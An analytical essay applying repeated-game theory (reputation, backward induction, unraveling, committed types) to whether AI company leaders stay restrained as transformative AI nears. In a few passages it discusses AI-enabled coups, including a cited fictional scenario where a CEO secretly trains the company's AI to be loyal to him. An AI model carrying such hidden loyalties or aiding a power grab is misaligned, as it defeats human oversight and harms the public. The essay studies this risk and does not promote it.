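# Final-Period Effects: Whether Reputation Still Restrains AI Company Leaders Near Transformative AI

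## Reputation as a restraint, and why an endpoint matters

In game theory, a final-period effect is a change in behaviour that occurs when people believe no later encounter can reward or punish what they do now. A shopkeeper who expects the same customers back next week has a reason not to cheat them, and that reason weakens in the week before the shop closes for good. Economists look for the effect in laboratory games, in the last years of a chief executive's tenure and in firms close to failure.

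The same reasoning may apply to the people who run AI companies. Some of them expect to build transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. A leader who has behaved well for years while regulators, business partners and the public watched might come to believe that the next move is the last that counts, because no one else will be able to constrain whoever makes it. Would that leader still have an incentive to behave well? Asking this does not imply that any actual leader plans to seize power, and a leader with firm principles may not need incentives at all.

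### Two games

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual model of the conflict between cooperating and exploiting someone else's cooperation. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R; if both defect, each receives the punishment payoff P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, note another common requirement, 2R > T + S, which ensures that players can't do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so two self-interested players who meet only once both defect and receive P, although each would have received R if both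 had cooperated.

A trust game better describes an AI company and the society around it, because their positions are less even. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) analyses a version in which a buyer moves first and either trusts a seller or walks away. If the buyer walks away, both get nothing. If the buyer trusts, the seller chooses between high effort, which benefits the buyer, and low effort, which harms the buyer and saves the seller some cost. A seller who will never face another buyer chooses low effort. The buyer anticipates this and walks away, so both miss a deal that would have benefited them.

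Society is like the buyer, and the AI company's leader is like the seller. Society extends trust when it lets the company build and deploy powerful systems under light supervision and takes its word about the risks. The leader then honours or abuses that trust. Because the leader chooses after society has committed itself, only society risks being exploited, whereas both players run that risk in the prisoner's dilemma.

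### When restraint pays

Suppose the two sides repeat the same encounter, called the stage game, with no fixed end. Society trusts the leader until the leader abuses that trust once, and then never trusts the leader again. The temptation, g, is the leader's one-time gain from breaking trust. The leader's standing, v, is the extra payoff per period from being trusted rather than distrusted. The discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period.

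An abuse brings in g at once. From the next period on it costs v every period, and those losses are worth dv, d²v, d³v and so on today, which add up to v × d/(1 − d). A leader who looks only to personal payoff therefore keeps faith when

g ≤ v × d/(1 − d).

*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) gives a small game with convenient numbers. A firm earns 2 per period when it works hard and its customers trust it. It earns 3 if it cuts its effort while they still trust it, and 1 once they have stopped. Both g and v are then 1, and the firm stays honest if d is at least one half. Cheating gains the firm 1 whatever the value of d, but it loses the firm 9 if d is 0.9 and only 0.25 if d is 0.2.

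Impatience can lower d, and so can doubt about whether the relationship will last. The chance of at least one more round is called the continuation probability. A perfectly patient leader who sees only a one-in-five chance of another round has a d of 0.2 and reasons just like the impatient firm. Game theorists call the weight that expected later dealings carry in a present decision the shadow of the future. As the continuation probability falls to zero, so does the right-hand side of the condition, and any positive temptation then outweighs the leader's reputation, however valuable it used to be. The calculation uses the probability the leader believes, so this can happen even when the end is not actually near.

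Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of payoffs that gives each player more than the others could hold that player to. Such patterns include lasting trust and, usually, lasting distrust. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called this abundance "an embarrassment of riches", and then turn to experiments to help address it.

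Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 papers in which 2,415 people made some 157,000 choices in prisoner's dilemmas, most of them repeated games that ended at random. By the seventh repeated game, 49% of players cooperated in the opening round when the payoffs and the continuation probability could support cooperation, against 14% when they could not. In a few of the games that could support it, hardly anyone cooperated. Experience also mattered a great deal. For one set of payoffs, they estimated that raising the continuation probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 adds 13 percentage points of cooperation in a person's first repeated game and 61 points by the fifteenth. Nobody has practised the approach to transformative AI, which is some reason to expect the prospect of future dealings, and its loss, to influence leaders less than the formula implies. But leaders have advisers and long business careers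 to draw on, which most laboratory volunteers lack.

The simple condition also rests on two generous assumptions. One is that partners see every abuse. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, analyzes the case where buyers see only results and good products sometimes fail by bad luck. Boycotting a seller forever after one failure would drive out honest sellers, so buyers have to end the boycott after a while, which weakens the deterrent. If honest effort costs half the price of a working product, d must exceed 0.5 to keep the seller honest when good products never fail, and 0.625 when one in five does.

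The other assumption is that the temptation to cheat stays the same size. Cabral relaxes it with a borrower whose projects are sometimes good and sometimes poor. For the lender to trust the borrower, reputation must be enough to deter the borrower even in the period when running off with the money looks most attractive, not just on average. Years of honest dealing under ordinary temptations are therefore weak evidence of how an AI company would behave under a temptation a hundred times larger.

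### Two meanings of reputation

Economists use the word "reputation" for two mechanisms, and an endpoint affects them differently. Cabral distinguishes between people expecting someone "to do something" and believing someone "to be something".

The formula above uses the "doing" sense of reputation, in which reputation is a record that triggers punishment once it shows a breach. Partners learn nothing about the leader's character and do not need to, as long as both sides know what would follow an abuse.

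In the "being" sense, partners are unsure what kind of person they face. The leader may be a committed type, who keeps promises whatever the incentives, or an opportunist, who keeps them only while doing so is beneficial. Mailath and Samuelson show that a little of this uncertainty can let a patient firm earn trust that the repeated game alone does not guarantee. Suppose customers think there is a small chance that a firm is incapable of slacking. Each time the firm works hard when they expected it to slack, they raise their estimate of that chance, until they trust the firm. Pei gets related results without assuming that any seller is incorruptible. Every seller in that model gains by cheating, some more than others, and those who gain more build a good reputation and then cut their effort while buyers still trust them.

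When no future interactions remain, a leader's record no longer restrains them if it worked only through the threat of later punishment. A correct belief that the leader is a committed type still holds, because such a person keeps promises even in the last round. But that belief is hard to form from the leader's record. An opportunist has good reason to imitate a committed type for as long as they benefit from it, so we would expect a spotless record from either.

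A company can also have a reputation. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, distinguished the name that people trust from the individuals behind it at any given time, so a good name can outlast them. A company may therefore have a long future to protect even when its leader does not.

### Who can punish an AI company

A sanctioning partner is anyone able to reward or punish an actor later. An AI company has many, and they control quite different things.

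| Sanctioning partner | What it can withhold |
|---|---|
| Regulators and legislators | Permission to operate, light supervision, favourable laws |
| Courts | Enforcement of contracts, protection against the state |
| Customers and investors | Revenue and capital |
| Suppliers | Chips, electricity, data-centre capacity |
| Employees | Skilled work, and silence about wrongdoing |
| Rivals | Cooperation on shared standards and safety |
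| Voters | Political tolerance |
| Foreign states | Access to markets and, at the extreme, peace |

The AI company Anthropic refused to drop limits on how the military could use its model Claude. In early 2026, according to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the Pentagon responded by threatening to change the company's terms under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said that no company working for the Pentagon could do business with it. Anthropic survived, though an opinion column in the Oman Observer, *The future we feared is already here*, had forecast that Hegseth's move would destroy it. The Pentagon took its business to a rival, OpenAI.

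The episode shows that partners can punish a company severely. It is weaker evidence that they reward restraint, since the Pentagon punished a company for insisting on limits. A leader who answers to several partners may come into conflict with one by keeping commitments to another.

Employees have a different kind of leverage, because a company cannot quickly replace the few people who know how to build its systems. Brookings' *Researchers united* argues that these employees could organise and demand a say in how their employers test models and choose research, and that they have hardly begun to use this power.

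### The claim under test

Sceptics about AI power grabs argue that an attempt would defeat itself by wrecking the relationships the leader's position depends on. Tom Davidson, a researcher who takes the danger of AI-enabled coups seriously, partly agreed in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025). He said that people who declare a military coup risk finding that the other organs of government and the big economic players will not "play ball". A reader commenting on *The US government may find it difficult to seize control*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that a united US government would not let a lab take over the world and would close the lab's data centres by force if necessary. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, which ranks the problem among the world's most pressing, acknowledges that people who hold power today, including voters and the media, will try very hard to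 keep it from newcomers.

The final-period reply is that ruining a relationship harms an actor only while the relationship would still have been worth having. A decisive move is an act that, if it succeeds, puts the actor beyond the reach of later punishment, and after that the relationship is no longer worth having. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that rulers whose power is secure could break their promises to everyone else and suffer nothing for it.

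The sceptics' argument is about v and the reply is about d, so both can be right. If standing is worth 100 per period and the temptation is worth 10, restraint fails only when d drops below one eleventh, or about 0.09. Standing worth that much would restrain a leader who only suspects that the end is near, but not one who is certain of it.

But the reply does not address a second argument in the sceptical claim, which is that Davidson's uncooperative institutions and the commenter's closed data centres would stop the power grab from succeeding, rather than punish it afterwards. Whether they could do so depends on power and hardly at all on reputation. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is the main statement of the worry that they could not, since even dictators now rely on other people's work and AI systems loyal to one person might end that reliance.

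Reputation cannot restrain abuses that partners do not see, whether or not there is an endpoint. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is a fictional scenario in which the chief executive sees government oversight approaching, feels that the "window to act is closing", and has the company's AI systems trained to be secretly loyal to him. The closing window resembles a last round, but his reputation does not suffer because nobody detects the betrayal, and his popularity keeps rising for years. The forecasters behind the scenario guess that, if AI systems themselves do not take over, there is a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator.

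The final-period reply could be wrong for several reasons. For one, a leader might not be tempted to defect in the last round, perhaps because they are committed to cooperating whatever the payoff, think defecting is too likely to fail, or don't want what it would gain them.

Even if people are tempted to betray their partners in the last round, the damage might stay there or spread to earlier rounds. If everyone expects betrayal in the final round, the round before it has no future cooperation to protect, and the same logic (backward induction) applies to the round before that. Game theorists call the result unraveling. If it happened among AI companies and their partners, trust would break down well before transformative AI arrived. If the temptation stays at the end, trust lasts longer, but opportunists also remain hard to tell from anyone else for longer.

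There might also be no last round, because courts, rivals and foreign states may still be able to reward and punish leaders after transformative AI. In that case the old condition still applies, and a leader who thinks otherwise is mistaken, though this would become clear only after the leader had acted on that belief.

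## The backward-induction argument for unraveling

In backward induction, a player works out what everyone will do in the last round of a game, takes that as settled, then works out the round before it, and so on back to the first. In a relationship with a known end, this reasoning produces unraveling.

### Three rounds, then N

Two players will play a prisoner's dilemma exactly three times, and each cares only about their own total score. In each round, each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

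The argument starts with round 3, the last round. Neither player can reward or punish the other afterward, so only that round's payoffs matter. Defecting earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector, so both players defect and get 1 each.

In round 2, both players know they will get 1 each in round 3 whatever they do now. This adds 1 to every outcome, so defecting is still better. It gives a player a total of 6 rather than 4 if the other cooperates, and 2 rather than 1 if the other defects. Both therefore defect again. In round 1, the two remaining rounds add 2 to every outcome, so both defect for the same reason. Each player ends up with 3, when both could have had 9 by cooperating throughout.

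The same step works for a game of any fixed length. If players are sure to defect in the last k rounds, those rounds add k to each player's payoff whatever happens in the round before, so they defect in that round too. Constant defection is therefore the only equilibrium, meaning a pattern of play in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Over N rounds, each player gets N instead of the 3N they would get from constant cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, call this the classic example of how a finite horizon can shrink the set of equilibria.

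The trust game between society and an AI company's leader unravels differently. In the last round the leader would abuse any trust, so society extends none. Nothing the leader does in the second-to-last round can change that refusal, so the leader would abuse trust then too, and society again withholds it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so society never trusts the leader and no betrayal happens. If unraveling were under way between AI companies and their partners, we should therefore expect early refusals of licences, capital or chips more than early scandals.

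The argument has four premises:

1. Everyone knows which round is the last.
2. Defection pays in that round.
3. Nothing that players do earlier changes how they play in it.
4. All this is common knowledge, and so is the players' rationality. Everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit.

### Two hard cases

The economist Reinhard Selten published his chain-store game in 1978 because backward induction led to a result he found implausible. *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) sets out the payoffs. A chain has branches in 20 towns. In each town, one after another, a local firm decides whether to open a competing shop. If the firm stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0.

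In the twentieth town, the chain has no later entrants to deter, so it shares the market, and the firm enters. A price war in the nineteenth town would not change that, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so all 20 firms enter and the chain earns 40. If the chain instead threatens a price war in the first 17 towns and shares only in the last three, it earns 91 if the threat keeps all 17 firms out. Even if ten of them enter and the chain fights every one, it earns 41.

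This is the chain-store paradox. The argument seems valid, but most people would rather run the chain by making threats, and most local firms would probably believe them. The paradox also shows that an endpoint can weaken the incentive to punish as well as the incentive to behave well. A regulator dealing with a series of AI companies is in much the same position as the chain. Shutting one company down has downsides, and the regulator would do it partly to deter the next one.

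Rosenthal's paper also contains the first version of what economists now call the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Continuing raises the combined payoff but leaves the player who continued slightly worse off if the other then stops. The table shows a four-decision version with the payoffs from Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998).

| Where the game stops | Ann gets | Bob gets |
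|---|---|---|
| Ann's first decision | 2 | 1 |
| Bob's first decision | 1 | 4 |
| Ann's second decision | 4 | 3 |
| Bob's second decision | 3 | 6 |
| Neither player ever stops | 6 | 5 |

At the last decision, Bob would stop because he prefers 6 to 5. Ann foresees this, so she would stop at the decision before his, taking 4 instead of 3. By the same reasoning, Bob would stop at his first decision, taking 4 instead of 3, and Ann stops at hers, taking 2 instead of 1. The game ends at once with 2 for Ann and 1 for Bob, when they could have had 6 and 5.

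### Does there have to be a last round?

The argument does not strictly need a known final date. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) gives an example without one. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays nothing, while a lone defector gets x and the victim loses 3. The chance of another round starts close to 1 and falls towards one half, but never below it. At one half, the expected total from future cooperation is 2. If x is 5, a defector gains 3 immediately, so after some round nothing can deter defection, and backward induction extends it from there back to the first round. If x is 4, the immediate gain is only 2 and cooperation can last.

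So a relationship can unravel even when no round is certain to be the last, as long as everyone can foresee a time when its future will be worth too little to sustain restraint. This seems closer to the situation of AI companies than a fixed date does, since nobody has announced a final round. But an uncertain end does not by itself cause unraveling, because the condition for restraint continues to hold if the chance of another round stays high enough.

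The players may also end the game themselves. In *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, Seven (2026) analyses two players who share a resource that either can liquidate at any time. Liquidation ends the relationship, so nobody can punish it. A player who liquidates alone gets five times as much as the other, and if both liquidate together, each gets two fifths of the lone liquidator's payoff. A player who expects both to liquidate next period will usually do better to liquidate now. Seven proves that if this holds in every period, and if the income from sharing eventually becomes negligible compared with the lone liquidator's payoff, both players liquidate immediately, even in a game with no last period. Rival companies that each feared the other's decisive move would face a similar pressure, though a company's move might fail, unlike liquidation in Seven's game.

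Benoît and Krishna report that the economist Ariel Rubinstein holds the opposite view, that players generally perceive repeated games as endless, even short ones with a known last round. They find it "rather curious" that otherwise rational people would see 20 rounds as infinitely many. They also point out that a model of endless play gives no particular reason to expect the defections that typically appear near the end.

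### Does last-round defection pay enough?

In the prisoner's dilemma above, someone who cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the hundredth gains 2 on a total of 300, or 0.02 per round. Perhaps many people would not bother. In *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, Radner (1980) studied firms that are satisfied with a profit within a small amount, epsilon, of what their best response would earn. In a long-lived industry such firms can go on colluding, because the profit from a well-timed betrayal is tiny when averaged over the industry's life.

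Benoît and Krishna mention two criticisms of this approach. First, a shortfall that is small on average can add up to a large total in a long game. Second, even if one limits the total instead, an amount that is small relative to the whole game may be large relative to what remains near the end. In round 100, the player chooses between 5 and 3 and keeps the 297 already earned either way. A leader contemplating a decisive move could face a far larger gap, so indifference to small gains offers little protection.

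Seven's paper, dated September 2026, also proposes a different way out of the backward-induction argument. In what Seven calls a simple Nash equilibrium, a player chooses how reliably to follow a rule, and that reliability is the same at every decision. For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the rule is Grim: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. A player can choose to follow Grim less reliably, but the change applies to every round, so the player cannot follow it for 99 rounds and drop it in the hundredth.

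Suppose a player becomes very slightly less reliable in a game of H rounds. The first lapse is then about equally likely to come in any round. It gains T − R once and costs R − P in each round that is left, and on average (H − 1)/2 rounds are left. Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of this kind exactly when

(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the condition holds whenever H is at least 3. The three-round game that unraveled completely before then supports cooperation in all three rounds.

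The formula treats the temptation as equal in every round, but the averaging also works when the last temptation is larger. In a ten-round game with the same payoffs otherwise, the last temptation could rise from 2 to 72 before cooperation failed. That much restraint depends on a single assumption, which Seven does not derive from anything more basic. The assumption is plausible for habits, and for company procedures that staff follow without asking how much time is left. It is much less plausible for a leader who has recognised a decisive move, because that leader has already singled out one round.

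### A reward kept back for the end

In the prisoner's dilemma, the last round goes the same way whatever happened before. Many other games have more than one equilibrium, and players can choose among them based on earlier conduct. Here is a prisoner's dilemma with a third option, Settle, and the row player's payoff listed first.

| | Cooperate | Settle | Fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 5 |
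| Settle | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Fight | 5, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player would gain by switching to Fight. Both settling is an equilibrium, and so is both fighting. If the game is played twice, the players can agree to cooperate in round 1, then settle in round 2 if both kept the agreement and fight if anyone broke it. Keeping the agreement earns a player 4 + 3 = 7, while breaking it earns 5 + 1 = 6. Both players therefore cooperate in round 1, even though they are perfectly rational and know which round is the last.

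It works because the gap between the good ending and the bad one, 2, is larger than the temptation, 1. If the payoff from fighting a cooperator were 7, the temptation would be 3 and one round of settling would not be enough. The players could then end with two rounds of settling, which together are worth 4 more than two rounds of fighting. Benoît and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved more generally that, under weak conditions, the folk theorem carries over to finitely repeated games that are long enough. Their 1996 paper states the main condition, which is that every player has two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game. The theorem therefore does not cover the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium.

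Players can also add the missing reward themselves. In another of Benoît and Krishna's examples, two business partners face a prisoner's dilemma in which a partner gains 3 by defecting. Each sets aside a small sum at the start, and with interest the money grows to a joint pot of 6 by the end. The partners must then name the same division of the pot or lose it. If they are patient and the game is long, the pot is enough to keep them cooperating.

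One weakness is that the punishment hurts both sides. After a betrayal in the two-round game, both players would get 3 by settling and only 1 by fighting, so both have reason to settle. If they expect to settle, the threat of a fight won't deter betrayal. Benoît and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, examined which equilibria survive when players can reopen the agreement in this way. Depending on the game, either a single payoff or a range of efficient payoffs survives in the long run.

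For AI companies, the reward could be an agreed share of whatever transformative AI produces, which partners would withhold from a company that broke its commitments. A leader who needs the partners' consent to collect that share has something to lose until the end. But if a decisive move succeeded, the leader would no longer need their consent, and the reward would stop restraining the leader when restraint mattered most.

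### Rational players and unexpected moves

Game theorists have argued most about the premise of common knowledge of rationality. Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that it leads to the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. The centipede and chain-store games are both of this kind.

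The objection starts from Bob's first decision in the centipede game. According to the argument, a rational Ann would already have stopped. If she went on instead, Bob has seen her do something the argument rules out, so he has little reason to rely on it to predict her next move. If he thinks she might go on again, he may do better to go on too and hope for 6 instead of taking 4. Ann can foresee this, which makes her surprising move look more sensible. Rosenthal had raised the problem in 1981, asking whether a player who unexpectedly gets a turn should ignore the evidence that the other is not playing as predicted.

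Binmore says in *Rationality and Backward Induction* that rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward-induction strategies after such a deviation, and he believes this is now generally accepted. He lists Philip Reny, Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden, who are also critics, among those who have tried, with varying success, to treat the problem formally.

Aumann's 1998 paper avoids the surprise. Suppose that rationality is common knowledge at the start, and that the last decision the players could reach is Ann's second. When Bob goes on at his first decision, he knows that Ann will stop next and leave him with 3. He could have had 4 by stopping, so going on was irrational, which contradicts the assumption. The same contradiction arises for every decision after the first, so Ann must stop immediately. This proof uses only the players' rationality at decisions they actually reach,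 and it needs no assumption about what would happen after a move that rational players never make.

The proof is convincing, but it assumes a great deal about the players. Aumann notes that knowledge must mean absolute certainty, and that even belief with probability 1 is not enough. The theorem also concerns what everyone is assumed to know at the start. If Ann does go on, that assumption was false, and Bob cannot use the theorem to decide what to do.

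In the framework of *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (Balkenborg and Winter, 1994), each player must know that the others will be rational at later decisions, but need not believe they were rational at earlier ones. Backward induction can therefore still hold after an unexpected move, but only if players don't take that move as evidence of what will happen next. An AI company's partners would find this very hard, since they surely judge character by conduct.

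Quite small doubts can reverse the result. Rosenthal assumed that a player picks the better of two moves with a probability of 0.5 plus 0.4 times the difference in payoff, up to a maximum of 1. At the last decision of Rosenthal's longer centipede, Player 2 gets 11 by stopping and 10 by going on, so the chance of going on is 10%. One step earlier, Player 1 can stop for 8 or go on and expect 7.3. The difference is smaller, so the chance of going on rises to 22%. It is about 36% one step before that, and it reaches 100% before the calculation gets back to the start. Similar doubts help the chain store. A local firm that thinks a price war more likely than not will stay out, and Rosenthal argues that compounding doubts would keep out a large share of the 20 firms. Doubt about what type of person the other player is can have a similar effect.

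### Defection without unraveling

In round 3 of the three-round game, the player defected because they knew the round was the last (premise 1) and defecting gave them a higher payoff in it (premise 2). The other player's beliefs didn't matter, because defecting was better against either move. The argument needed premises 3 and 4 only when it moved back to round 2. Last-round defection therefore requires only the first two premises, while unraveling requires all four.

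The first two premises are also easier to satisfy than they look, because only the defector has to believe them for last-round defection to occur. Unraveling requires the partners to believe them too, and to be sure that everyone else does. Suppose a leader privately concludes that the next move is the last that counts, while regulators, investors and employees expect to deal with the company for decades. They have no reason to withdraw their trust early, so the leader still has all of it in the last round and can abuse it.

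## How a few committed types keep cooperation going until near the end

Backward induction works only if players are certain that everyone will defect whenever it benefits them. Three papers in a 1982 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* examined what happens when players slightly doubt this. In all three, one player might be a committed type, and even a tiny chance of that can prevent unraveling until near the end of the game.

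### A player who might be bound to tit-for-tat

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) offers an explanation for why people in experiments cooperate for a while in games where, by backward induction, they never should. It still assumes the players are rational and selfish, and changes only what one of them knows about the other.

Ann and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times. In each round, each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets a, which is more than 1, and the other gets b, which is negative. Ann thinks there is a small probability q that Bob can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Ann's previous move. Otherwise, Bob is an ordinary rational player. Bob knows which type he is.

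The proof compares what a rational Bob gets by copying tit-for-tat with what he gets by breaking the pattern.

1. If Bob ever does something that tit-for-tat would not do, Ann knows that he is rational. Backward induction then applies, and both get nothing from the remaining rounds.
2. If Ann defected in the last round, a rational Bob defects now. Tit-for-tat would retaliate, so forgiving her would give him away.
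3. Ann can always cooperate until Bob defects, and defect from then on. With n rounds left, this earns her n if Bob is bound to tit-for-tat and b at worst if he is not, so she can count on at least qn + b. If she has just defected, she has to sit through one round of retaliation first, and can count on q(n − 1) + 2b.
4. Ann's guarantee also holds if a rational Bob copies tit-for-tat. Someone who plays tit-for-tat can fall behind the other player by one unanswered defection at most, which is a gap of a − b. Bob can therefore count on at least q(n − 1) + 3b − a.
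5. Breaking the pattern earns Bob at most a now and nothing later. Keeping to it earns him at least b now, plus his guarantee for the rounds after that. Keeping to it is better whenever n is greater than (2a − 4b + 2q)/q.

If a is 1.5, b is −1 and q is 10%, the last expression comes to 7.2/0.1, or 72. As long as more than 72 rounds remain, a rational Bob behaves exactly as if he were bound to tit-for-tat. This threshold doesn't depend on the length of the game, so he behaves this way for only the first 28 rounds of a 100-round game, but for the first 9,928 rounds of a 10,000-round game.

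Ann might still defect in some early rounds, but each defection hurts her, which limits how often she can do it. With these numbers, there are at most about 236 rounds in which anyone defects, however long the game is. If we exclude equilibria where both players would do better in another equilibrium, nobody defects while more than 73 rounds remain.

Kreps and colleagues call these bounds loose. In their example, Ann is certain that Bob plays tit-for-tat. The formula allows for defection in the last ten rounds, but Ann would defect only in the last one. So Bob might stop cooperating at most 72 rounds before the end, and he may well continue for much longer.

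Ann doesn't need to have the doubt herself. Suppose she knows that Bob is an ordinary rational player, but Bob isn't sure that she knows. He goes on copying tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling her, and she pretends to be fooled because she profits from his cooperation. The same happens if Bob knows that she knows, but Ann isn't sure of that, and so on for further levels of such uncertainty. Regulators and investors could all privately consider the leader of an AI company an opportunist and still deal with the company as if they trusted it. A public scandal could then end their cooperation even if they learned nothing new about the leader from it.

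### When only one side's tastes are in doubt

Tit-for-tat ties each round to the one before. It might seem more natural to suppose that some people simply like cooperating with those who cooperate with them. Kreps and colleagues tested this idea in a second model, in which a player may enjoy mutual cooperation so much that their payoff from exploiting a cooperator would be less than 1.

If each player thinks the other might enjoy mutual cooperation, there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate until the last few rounds. There are also equilibria in which they don't, because even two people who enjoy cooperating will defect if each expects the other to. And if only one player's tastes are in doubt, cooperation never starts. Suppose everyone knows that Ann has ordinary payoffs, while Bob may enjoy cooperating. Ann will defect in the last round. Bob expects this, so he defects too, whatever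 his tastes, because cooperating alone would leave him worse off. Nothing that happened earlier can change this, so by backward induction both defect in every round.

This is bad news for restraint between rival AI companies, whose position resembles a prisoner's dilemma. One leader's known preference for mutual restraint is not enough to sustain it if everybody is sure that the other leader doesn't share that preference. Cooperation between society and a leader is more promising because society moves first. A leader who likes honouring trust can do so after receiving it, so uncertainty about only the leader's preferences can support cooperation.

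### The trust game with a 1% chance of commitment

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, analyzed a one-sided game of this kind, based on Selten's chain store. The local firms think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. If a firm stays out whenever a price war is at least 50% likely, then with n towns left it stays out as long as the chance that the chain enjoys price wars exceeds (1/2)^n. A one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to keep every firm out until only ten towns remain.

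The same method applies to the trust game. Suppose that in each round society gains 1 if the leader honours its trust, loses 1 if the leader abuses it, and gets 0 if it withholds trust. Society therefore trusts the leader whenever it thinks the leader is at least 50% likely to honour that trust. The leader gets 1 for honouring trust, 2 for abusing it, and 0 if society withholds it. A committed leader always honours trust, while an opportunist wants the highest total payoff over all rounds. A single abuse proves that the leader is an opportunist, who can then expect no more trust. Society initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the leader is committed.

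In the last round, an opportunist abuses any trust, so society trusts a leader only if it thinks that leader is at least 50% likely to be committed.

When two rounds are left and society's belief that the leader is committed is below 50%, an opportunist has to be unpredictable. If opportunists always honoured trust at this point, society would learn nothing from it and would refuse trust in the last round, so the opportunist would do better to abuse it straight away. But if opportunists always abused trust, honouring it would convince society that the leader was committed, and the opportunist would rather do that and collect 2 in the last round. The opportunist therefore honours trust just often enough that a leader who does so has a 50% chance of being committed. By Bayes' rule, the overall probability of honour is then twice society's belief. Society trusts only if that probability is at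 least 50%, so its belief must be at least 25%. The same reasoning gives a threshold of 12.5% with three rounds left, and one half to the power n with n rounds left.

A belief of 1% lies between (1/2)^6, which is 1.6%, and (1/2)^7, which is 0.8%, so trust is completely safe until seven rounds remain. The table shows what happens after that to a leader who has never abused that trust.

| Rounds left | Society's belief that the leader is committed | Chance that society trusts | Chance that an opportunist honours trust |
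|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 1% | 100% | 64% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 50% | 49% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 50% | 48% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 50% | 47% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% | 43% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Society trusts half the time in the last six rounds because this leaves the opportunist indifferent between honouring and betraying trust. Honouring trust earns 1 now and an even chance of 2 in the next round, which together are worth the same on average as the 2 from betraying it now. This only requires that neither side can predict the other, not that either deliberately chooses at random.

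In a game of 100 rounds, if society starts with a 1% belief that a leader is committed, cooperation is safe for the first 93 rounds. A starting belief of 10% would extend this only to the first 96. This is encouraging if committed leaders are rare, since a few of them do nearly as much good as many.

But society has learned nothing about the leader from those 93 rounds of perfect conduct, because an opportunist would have behaved just as well. Economists call this pooling. Society still sees a 1% chance that the leader is committed, as it did at the start. Even if the leader then passes every test before the final round, that chance is only 50% when the final round begins. An AI company with a long history of kept promises may deserve trust for the next round, when both types would still keep their promises, but that history is a poor guide to what its leader would do in the last round.

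Pooling also hurts committed leaders. Once society withholds trust in this game, it can't learn more and never trusts again, so a committed leader keeps society's trust to the end only one time in 64.

All this assumes that society knows how many rounds remain. That knowledge makes it wary near the end, and most relationships in the model break down before the last round. If only the leader knows that the last round has come, the few committed types still lead society to trust as it would with eight or more rounds to go, even though there is a 99% chance that the leader is an opportunist.

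### Which committed types people imagine

The third paper in the 1982 issue, Milgrom and Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982), models the chain store differently. Every chain would rather share a market than fight over it, but entrants think there is a small chance that the chain follows a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. Without that chance, entrants could not use the chain's past behaviour to predict what it will do next, and Milgrom and Roberts see this as the central problem in Selten's paradox.

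As the probability that rules commit the chain to fighting entrants shrinks towards zero, so does the probability of a price war, but the chain's threat still deters some entrants. A threat can therefore work even if nobody ever sees it carried out. The chain's reputation is also more valuable when more markets are still to come, so the chain becomes willing to share a market with an entrant only as the end approaches.

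In the chain-store game, the type that everyone imitates is a bully. Just as a small chance that a leader is incorruptible makes opportunists act honestly, a small chance that a leader will retaliate against any regulator who interferes can make opportunists retaliate too. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that by choosing which kind of irrational player people have in mind, we can obtain any outcome that the folk theorem allows in an endless game, however small the chance of meeting such a player. Kreps and Wilson had already suspected something similar, and warned that an analyst cannot use game theory to decide which doubts to assume.

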